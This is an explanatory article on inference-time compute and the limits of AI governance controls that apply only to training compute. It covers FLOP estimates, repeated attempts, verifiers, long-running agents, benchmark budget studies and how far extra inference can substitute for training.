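# Inference-time compute and the limits of controls on AI training

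## Training, inference and the controls that cover only training

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained AI model, and training compute is the computing power used to make it. Many government rules for advanced AI, and several treaties that researchers have proposed, put duties or limits on large training runs but leave people free to run the finished models. Lawmakers and researchers designed most of these controls when developers were improving models mainly by making them larger and feeding them more data. That has partly changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, found that recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra compute at the time of use. A control on training alone may miss whatever part of a model's ability comes from inference compute.

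### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer combines with a piece of text to predict what comes next. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, short chunks that in English are often a word or part of one. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) divides a model's life into three stages. During pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. During post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. During deployment, people use the model through a chat window or other software, and the weights normally stay the same.

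Running the model is inference, no matter who does it or when. A deployed chatbot runs inference every time a user asks it a question. Developers also run inference during post-training, because the model has to produce attempts before anyone can reward them.

Training and inference run on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. Developers link thousands of these chips into clusters inside data centres. The same chips can train models and run them, but they depend on one another more when training a single large model, because they must constantly exchange results.

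The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A FLOP count is a total, like kilometres driven, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at top speed for a week.

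### Two approximations

Two rules of thumb cover most of the arithmetic in this field:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The estimates of 2 FLOP per parameter per token for inference and 6 for training go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Inference consists only of the forward pass, in which each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change to reduce the error. *CWM* (2025) explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because the computer needs gradients (the direction and size of each correction) both for the weights and for the inputs to each layer. This adds about 4 FLOP, bringing the training total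 to about 6. *Truncate or Not?* (2026), a study of models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, still counts 2 FLOP for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models include a small example. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A hundred A100s running at half their top speed would need about eight weeks.

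Running the same model takes 2 × 3.8 × 10^9, or 7.6 × 10^9, FLOP per token, counting tokens in both the question and the answer. An exchange of 500 tokens takes 3.8 × 10^12 FLOP, which one A100 could do in about a hundredth of a second at its peak arithmetic rate. The real time is longer because the chip must keep fetching weights from memory. About 20 billion such exchanges would use as much compute as the training did. A reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, might use 50,000 tokens on one hard question. At that length, 200 million questions would match the training run. In general, inference has used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

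The factor of 2 is an approximation that leaves out the compute needed to relate each new token to all the earlier ones. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this extra compute is small for short texts, but it equals the amount the simple formula counts once the text's length in tokens is about twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). For a model 4,096 numbers wide, that happens at around 49,000 tokens. The simple formula therefore understates the compute that reasoning models use for long answers. It also assumes a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, but many large models use only some of their weights on each token.

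Total inference compute is summed over every user, while compute per task is the amount a model uses on one question or job. A popular chatbot can have a vast total and use a tiny amount per task. When researchers say that inference compute makes a model more capable, they mean compute per task. The total was an ordinary business cost long before anyone worried about it as a source of capability. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model, and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in its lifetime, can save 17% of training and inference compute combined by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. The developer uses more compute in training so that each token takes less compute to serve.

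### Why regulators chose training compute

Regulators wanted to identify the few models that might do large-scale harm without burdening everyone else. Training compute looked like a good way to do this, mainly because of the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and found that their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell smoothly as training compute rose. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. On their fit, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Lower loss tended to go with better performance on useful tasks, and for some years the models with the most training compute were, broadly, the most capable.

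Compute also had practical advantages for regulators that data and algorithms lacked. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four: large clusters are detectable, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity; governments can restrict access to physical chips far more easily than to ideas; computing power is easy to measure; and a handful of companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

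Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case for thresholds, meaning amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. A developer can calculate the amount cheaply and estimate it before training begins, so a regulator can require good security during the run. Tests of a model's capabilities can only be done once the model exists. A cloud company can also check the amount without seeing the developer's data or design. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, the duties fall on firms that can afford them. Heim and Koessler estimated that, at 2024 rental prices, the final training run would cost roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

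They also argued that the measure is hard to dodge, because a developer who cuts training compute while keeping the same design and methods ends up with a weaker and so less risky model. Inference compute challenges this claim the most, since the claim holds only if the developer has no other way to get the lost ability back.

Heim and Koessler called training compute a very crude proxy for risk, because compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability and capability tracks risk, each only imperfectly. They therefore wanted thresholds to serve as an "initial filter". Models above the threshold would be examined more closely to determine what safeguards they need. They acknowledged that pre-training might one day matter less to a model's final abilities, but they expected any such change to be gradual.

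Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and argued that no government had justified its chosen number. Small models were also improving fast. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and many small models beat far larger ones. Hooker wanted thresholds that move with each year's models, and an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

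Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model's size does not determine its training compute. By the Commission's figures, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens used more compute than the 3.8-billion-parameter model above. A small model that beats a big one may have had a longer training run. But Hooker also pointed out that developers can use compute after training, by having a model reason step by step or by generating many answers and keeping the best, and that a training threshold does not count this compute. That objection has become stronger since Hooker published it in July 2024. In September, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model whose mathematics scores rose as it used more compute per question.

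Both sides cited the same estimate, that improvements made after pre-training could be worth a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Hooker saw this as a gap in the thresholds. Heim and Koessler thought regulators could leave such improvements out of the compute count and catch them when they tested the model. They had a fair practical reason, since fine-tuning at the time usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Their approach works for any model that crosses the threshold and gets tested, but it misses a model that stays below the threshold and becomes much more capable when someone runs it with more inference compute.

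### Duties on models and limits on training

Training-only controls come in two families, and extra inference gets around them in different ways.

Threshold duties apply once a model's training compute passes a set amount. The developer must then, for example, notify a regulator, test for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act works this way, as did a since-revoked US executive order. These duties don't forbid the training run, and their weakness is that they don't apply to models that stay below the threshold.

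Limits on training restrict who may use a large cluster to train models and how large the training runs may be. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for countries to verify such limits. Each specialised chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, the developer would keep records of every training run, and inspectors would check a sample of chips to see whether the snapshots match the records. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Under a later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), member states would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. Monitors would first determine whether chips are training new models or running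 existing ones. The weak point here is a large cluster that really is used only for inference.

Some measures fall outside both families. Heim and Koessler note that the US order also required anyone who owned a cluster above a certain speed to report it, whatever its use. Export controls on chips are broader still, since a country that cannot buy the chips cannot use them to train or run models.

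### The promise to restricted states, and the dilemma

States that accept limits on training, or have limits forced on them, are promised in return that the limits will apply only to frontier training, the very large runs that produce the most capable models, and that ordinary use will stay free. Shavit based this arrangement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and inspections let countries have the fuel without the bomb material. By Shavit's count, nine countries have nuclear weapons while 33 have nuclear power. Shavit's design would likewise leave personal computers and small-scale training alone. Shavit also hoped that the United States and China might avoid or reverse some restrictions if they could agree on permitted uses for export-controlled chips and verify them.

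How much freedom the promise gives depends on where the threshold is set. Under the 2025 draft treaty, the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example would need approval, even though that model is far from the frontier. In practice, such a treaty leaves people free to use models that already exist. That is probably what matters for most of an economy, because a hospital or a software firm needs a model to work with but has little reason to train a large one.

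The nuclear bargain depends on the fact that burning reactor fuel to make electricity does not by itself produce a bomb. Shavit acknowledged a similar assumption for AI, that the scheme is useful only as long as the most advanced models require large-scale training. Inference scaling challenges that assumption. In Ord's hypothetical example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. Ord adds that current methods often reach a plateau, beyond which more compute does not improve performance. But the extra compute need not go to every task. Someone could use 100,000 times more on a few important tasks and run everything else as before.

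If running models can also produce frontier capability, a control that exempts inference leaves a gap that widens as methods for using inference improve. Covering inference, however, means controlling the activity that restricted states were told they could keep. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) accepts this drawback and proposes an international agency to oversee both the training and the running of AI, with legal limits on computation. Shavit would not extend controls as far as people's own computers, and considered hardware policing of them ethically unacceptable.

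Neither side of the dilemma is absolute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, writes that "compute governance today is a governance of training" and argues that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. Heim and Koessler never used a word as strong as "determines", and Ansari would still keep the thresholds as a first screen. Ord would too, because a model with a great deal of training also gains from extra inference and will probably stay ahead of a model with less. A limit on inference need not affect every user if it can single out tasks that each use a very large amount of compute. A plain FLOP count cannot do this. On the small model above, one problem that takes five billion tokens has a bearing on the frontier and ten million exchanges of 500 tokens do not, but both use about the same amount of compute.

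## How answers improve with the compute spent on them

To use five billion tokens on one problem, a model can reason at great length, attempt the problem thousands of times, search through partial solutions, or work in a team of agents. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such uses of extra compute test-time scaling. The methods differ in how much each extra token improves the answer, and most of them depend on a person or program that can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

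### Longer chains of reasoning

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so it can do very little computation on a hard question if it must answer within its first few tokens. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more. Each new token also depends on the text the model has already written, so later steps can build on the results of earlier ones.

OpenAI built its o1 product around this. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when the current one was failing. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. That difference reflects both new training and longer answers. The effect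 of longer answers shows more clearly in o1's own scores, which rose steadily with the compute spent per question when OpenAI plotted it on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor.

Errors accumulate in long chains of reasoning. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself will finish 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) gave five small reasoning models simple tasks of adjustable length, such as adding up a list of numbers, with 100 random examples at each length. The chance of a right answer fell in the same way, roughly exponentially, as the list grew. It dropped by almost two-thirds with every 26 extra numbers for the smallest model, and with about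 every 364 for the largest. A model that checks and corrects its own work can avoid this decline, and o1's training was meant to teach it to do that.

### Many attempts at the same problem

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, the successor to o1, and its results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but had been very hard for language models. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes tests on 100 private puzzles at two levels of compute. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times the compute. The published token counts imply about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both levels, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The estimated price rose from $26 to $4,560 per puzzle, when ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one.

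OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on some of the public ARC-AGI puzzles and never sold it. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version, which scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to the news site The Decoder.

The mathematics of repeated attempts is short. Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p, and it fails all of k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

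1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. When p is 1%, that average is 100 attempts. The chance of at least one success is then 63% after 100 attempts and over 99.9% after 1,000. If p is zero, more attempts don't help.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this on a large scale in *Large Language Monkeys*, measuring coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, one open model solved 15.9% of the problems with a single attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. By the formula, if the model had the same 15.9% chance on every fault, 250 attempts would have repaired practically all of them. It repaired only 56%, so its chance per attempt must have varied widely between faults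 and been close to zero for many of them.

### Recognising the right answer

High coverage helps a user little if they cannot tell which answer is right. On MATH, a set of mathematical word problems, Brown and colleagues raised the share of problems that a model with 8 billion parameters solved at least once from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They then tried three common ways of picking one answer: a majority vote, a second model that scores each solution, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

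Voting among many attempts helps when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong answer. If the right answer comes up in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer in more than 10%, a vote among enough attempts will almost always find it. If the right answer comes up in 1% of attempts and one wrong answer in 20%, the vote returns the wrong answer, and more attempts make that more certain. On the AIME, voting among 64 attempts per problem raised o1's score from 74% to 83%. With 1,000 attempts ranked by a trained scoring program, o1 reached 93%.

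In fields with automatic checkers, higher coverage leads directly to higher performance. Programmers write tests that compare a program's output with the expected output, and proof checkers such as Lean verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. The model wrote many more programs than that, and a selection method chose which to submit. It scored 213 points, while a random choice would have averaged 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the contest's tests replaced the selection method, and the model scored 362, above the gold-medal line.

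In practice, checkers make mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent verdicts on the same code, and that in another collection the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected some correct programs. Accepting wrong answers is a worse error than rejecting correct ones, which mostly just means the model needs more attempts. If 1% of attempts at a problem are right, and a checker passes every right answer along with 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the answers it passes will be wrong, however many attempts the model makes.

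### Guided search

Judging partial solutions can save a great deal of compute. If a problem has ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, a complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average, so a first success takes about 10,000 steps. If a perfect evaluator checked each step before the model continued, the model would need about two tries per step, or 20 steps in all.

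Chess and Go programs have long worked this way, examining possible future positions and following up the promising ones. Researchers have built similar tree searches around language models. The program has the model generate several possible next steps, uses an evaluator to score them, extends the best and goes back to an earlier branch if they fail. ARC Prize speculated that o3 did something similar, with another model judging its chains of thought, but OpenAI had not explained how the system worked. A model can also do some of this searching within a single long chain of thought, without a separate search program, by dropping one approach and trying another.

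No such evaluator is perfect outside a few formal subjects. ARC Prize pointed out that when one model judges another's reasoning in words, without testing it on the real task, it may judge wrongly on unfamiliar problems. A search would then use its compute on the wrong branches.

### Why performance rises in equal steps

Plotted against inference compute on a logarithmic axis, performance often looks like a straight line, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. Using 172 times the compute raised o3's score on ARC-AGI by 11.8 points, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. Voting with o1 on the AIME produced about the same gain per tenfold increase.

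The repeated-attempts formula shows one way this can happen. A benchmark might have four equally large groups of problems, which the model solves in 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of attempts. The table gives the share of each group that the model solves at least once.

| Attempts | 10% group | 1% group | 0.1% group | 0.01% group | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
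| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

After a slow start, each tenfold increase adds about 25 points, because it brings the next group of problems within reach. The size of the step depends on how the difficulties are spread, so it reflects the benchmark as much as the model. The line must eventually flatten, once the only problems left, if any, are those the model has no chance of solving. Brown and colleagues fitted a related formula to their coverage curves. It matched most of them well, though they found it less exact than the scaling laws for training.

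Each equal step of improvement multiplies the cost by ten, so two further steps cost 100 times the present budget and four cost 10,000 times. Someone starting from a tiny budget can buy the first few steps for cents, while someone already spending thousands of dollars per task may not be able to afford the next one.

### Agents that work for hours or days

An agent is a model running in a loop. A program gives the model a goal, and the model replies with an action, such as running some code. The program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model replies with the next action. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that a single task can involve hundreds of calls to the model.

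Token counts for agents are very large partly because the model reprocesses its history at every call. An agent with a history of 100,000 tokens that makes 100 calls processes 10 million tokens, even if it generates very few. Software can store and reuse much of that computation, so the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token overstates the compute used for reprocessing. To keep the history within the model's input limit, the program running the agent periodically replaces older parts with a summary, which is called compaction.

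The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much agents benefit from larger token budgets. Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely changed its results, because agents lost track of their work or could not recover from failures. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular ran private sets of cybersecurity tasks with far larger budgets than usual. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at that limit cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so a person of modest means could afford many. The samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents'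 Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% on longer exercises between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau.

AISI also translates these gains into human working time. It estimates the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models on a set of short cybersecurity tasks. Across 289 security and software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed grew nearly in proportion to the human time, with millions of tokens needed for a task that takes a person an hour. A tight budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a tester who sets one may mistake an agent that ran out of tokens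 for one that lacked the ability. Tight budgets also hide part of the trend, because the lengths grew about 60% faster over the past year when AISI measured them with the larger budget.

Security tasks could be a special case, so it matters how other subjects behave. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same simple agent program and ran them on five public benchmarks, with up to 100 tasks from each. Every model had ten runs at every task, with 5 to 30 million tokens per run, and could submit as many as 999 answers. In half of the runs the program told the model whether each answer was right. The average gains over the budgets that testers typically use were:

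| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
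| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The figures for the two software benchmarks are small because typical budgets for software tasks are already so large that most of the gain comes before them. AISI's July article starts from a smaller budget and puts the gain on the same benchmarks at about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. All of the figures are also somewhat high, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its answers was right, even in runs where the model had no way to tell which one was.

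They also compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, at least one of the ten short runs succeeded on 61% of the questions, while the long run succeeded on 42%. On FrontierMath the average difference was under 3 points, and three of the newest models did better with one long run. Newer models generally made better use of a long run, mainly because they solved harder tasks and failed less often, and to a lesser extent because they needed fewer tokens.

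MirrorCode, which the research group Epoch AI built with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has the largest budgets of any public benchmark. An agent must rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code or getting human help (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished one in 14 hours for $251, while Epoch AI and METR think a person would need 2 to 17 weeks (Clark, *Import AI 466*, 2026). A single run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600 (The Decoder, *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*), whereas older software benchmarks often stop at $1 to $10 per task. Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt on its leaderboard, and models still fail some programs. The originals are open-source, so the models had probably seen many of them in training. Epoch AI does not think that memory explains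 most of the successes, but cannot rule out that it helped.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The most striking use of inference compute so far is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, settles one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth fluid, starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

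OpenAI assigned groups of agents to different versions of the question, with one group trying to prove that the flow always stays smooth and another trying to prove that it can break down. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. About 100 of them first settled a related question about fluids without friction in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to this one, gave them that result, and periodically had another AI system collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

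The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. If the 10,000 agents wrote all the tokens, each wrote 13 million, or about 41 per second. One agent writing at that speed would have needed about a century. OpenAI did not give the model's size, but even a model that used a trillion parameters on every token would need only about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP to write that much, less than 3% of a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Reading input tokens would add to this, perhaps a good deal. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

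The result depended on more than the number of agents. They ran on an unreleased model that was much stronger than anything OpenAI sold, and partway through OpenAI replaced it with a version that had been trained further. Nobody has reported what 100 or 1,000 agents would have achieved on the same problem. Quanta Magazine traces the agents' approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced similar breakdowns with less well-behaved forces. Credit for the result is also disputed. OpenAI started after hearing rumours about work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI denies having seen their work, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

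### Where more compute stops helping

Ord expects inference to help most with tasks that have objectively verifiable answers, and with tasks that take people a long time. The budget studies broadly agree. On HealthBench, which marks answers against doctors' guides rather than a simple right answer, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model got feedback from the program on whether each one was right, and 9 points when it did not.

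One cause of plateaus is that models stop producing new answers. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback, more than nine runs in ten on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, long before its tokens ran out. The repeated-attempts formula no longer applied because the attempts had stopped being independent. The early endings are partly due to the experimenters' choice to stop a run after three equivalent answers in a row. Starting afresh can help, although a patient would still need some way to know which answer to trust. On HealthBench, ten separate short runs produced at least one above-average answer in 78% of cases, against 50% for a single long run.

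Ord describes a plateau after a few orders of magnitude of extra compute per task. This finding comes from a 2023 analysis, before reasoning models existed, and the plateau seems to have moved since. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, from May and August 2025, levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving up to larger budgets. A plateau measured on one generation of models does not reliably predict where the next will level off.

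Beyond some point, extra runtime can also be wasted on attempts that won't succeed. AISI and Irregular recommend tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt and a success rate of 1%, the cost per success is $1,000. As AISI and Irregular raised the budget per attempt on difficult tasks, the cost per success first fell, because more attempts had time to succeed, and then rose, because hopeless attempts ran longer.

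Sometimes longer reasoning makes answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that someone had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statistics or computer code, and then asked how many fruits the person had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was statistics, and to about 80% when it was code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed less. In its reasoning, Claude often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractions.

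The largest drop in the study calls for more caution. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. The researchers took five answers to each question and ranked them by length, so confusion may have caused the length rather than the reverse. The drop did not appear when they told the same model how long to reason. The results for Claude Opus 4 are stronger evidence, because that model got worse when the researchers raised its reasoning budget.

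Gema and colleagues built these tasks to look for failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Training can also change how reasoning length affects accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound. Its accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalised needless length, accuracy peaked at 77.1%, with reasoning chains of only 35 to 40 tokens.

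## Whether extra inference can make up for less training

A limit on training keeps a model from gaining the ability that a larger training run would have added. A user may recover some of that ability by running the smaller model for longer. How much depends on the amount of extra inference compute needed to match a given increase in training compute. For example, ten times the inference compute might improve a model's results as much as five times the training compute would have. The measured tradeoff differs a good deal between tasks and holds only over a limited range.

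### The first estimates

Most later work draws on *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, which Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI published in 2023. They studied five techniques, including tree search, repeated attempts and chains of thought. They could not give one precise figure for the tradeoff, but Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique can cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten if the other rises by somewhat more than a factor of ten. For example, AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that solved programming problems by writing many candidate programs, could have reached the same results with a tenth of the training compute and about 32 times the inference compute.

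Villalobos and Atkinson expected a combination of techniques to save at most two or three orders of magnitude, because the savings from techniques that work in similar ways don't add together. They made an exception for tasks where a program can easily check answers and failed attempts do no harm, and thought a million times the inference could make up for a thousand times less training on those tasks. They expected few economically important tasks to meet these conditions, but named hacking and chip design as possible examples.

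Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates that using ten times as much inference compute is equivalent to using 3 to 10 times as much training compute. That range is based on Villalobos and Atkinson's report and on a 2021 study by Andy Jones of programs that play the board game Hex. Neither covers reasoning models, and a Hex program can always determine who has won, while most users of language models can't be as certain that an answer is right.

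### A small model against a larger one

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on problems from MATH. They asked whether a fixed total of compute was better used to train the larger model or to run the smaller one for longer. The smaller model could search through partial solutions using a trained scoring program, or revise its own answers. The larger model answered each question once.

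The amount of extra inference available to the smaller model depends on how heavily people will use it. Suppose it takes X FLOP to train and Y FLOP to run over its lifetime. A model with M times the parameters, trained on the same data, takes M times as much of both. To use the same total, the smaller model can multiply its inference by a factor k, where

X + kY = M(X + Y), so k = M + (M − 1) × X/Y

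By the rules of thumb for training and inference, X/Y is three times the ratio of training tokens to inference tokens. With M = 14, a developer can give the smaller model about 258 times its normal inference if they expect to process 0.16 inference tokens for every training token, but only 16 times if they expect to process 22.

Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the smaller model got them right in 2,048 attempts. The smaller model with extra inference generally did better on easy and medium questions, or with light use, while the larger model often did better on hard questions, or with heavy use. On the hardest fifth, no method of using extra inference helped much. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

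The comparison favors the smaller model, since the larger one got no extra inference. It also measures efficiency, which is not quite what matters under a training limit. Someone barred from training the larger model might accept using a lot of extra inference compute to replace a little training compute. For them, the important result is that extra inference gave almost no improvement on the hardest questions.

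*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model in which a judge picks the best of several answers. In this model, extra inference beats extra training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) is more favourable to inference. It finds that small models with a well-chosen search method can beat much larger ones on two sets of contest mathematics problems while using 100 to 1,000 times less total compute, including pre-training. However, the small models that beat frontier reasoning models had already been trained to reason, and contest mathematics is among the subjects best suited to inference scaling.

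A developer who plans to use a lot of inference compute can also train the model differently. The usual guide for training is the Chinchilla rule, a formula for dividing a training budget between model size and data. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that if the developer plans to draw many answers per question, the best model for a given budget is much smaller than the rule prescribes and is trained on far more data. Its forecasts for runs of 10^25 FLOP extrapolate well beyond the models in the experiments. If they hold, the exchange rates above probably understate what a developer could achieve under a training limit, because nobody designed the models behind those rates to get around one.

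### Estimates for reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On three tests of science and mathematics, the improvement from early reasoning models was equivalent to using roughly ten times the pre-training compute. That figure combines the effects of reinforcement learning and longer answers, so it does not measure the effect of extra inference alone.

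Ord has tried to separate the effects of inference and reinforcement learning using OpenAI's charts for o1. On the AIME, 100 times more inference raised the score from around 20% to around 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the effect of 100 times more inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises caution because the estimate depends on a few points read off charts without numbers on one axis, and developers have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since.

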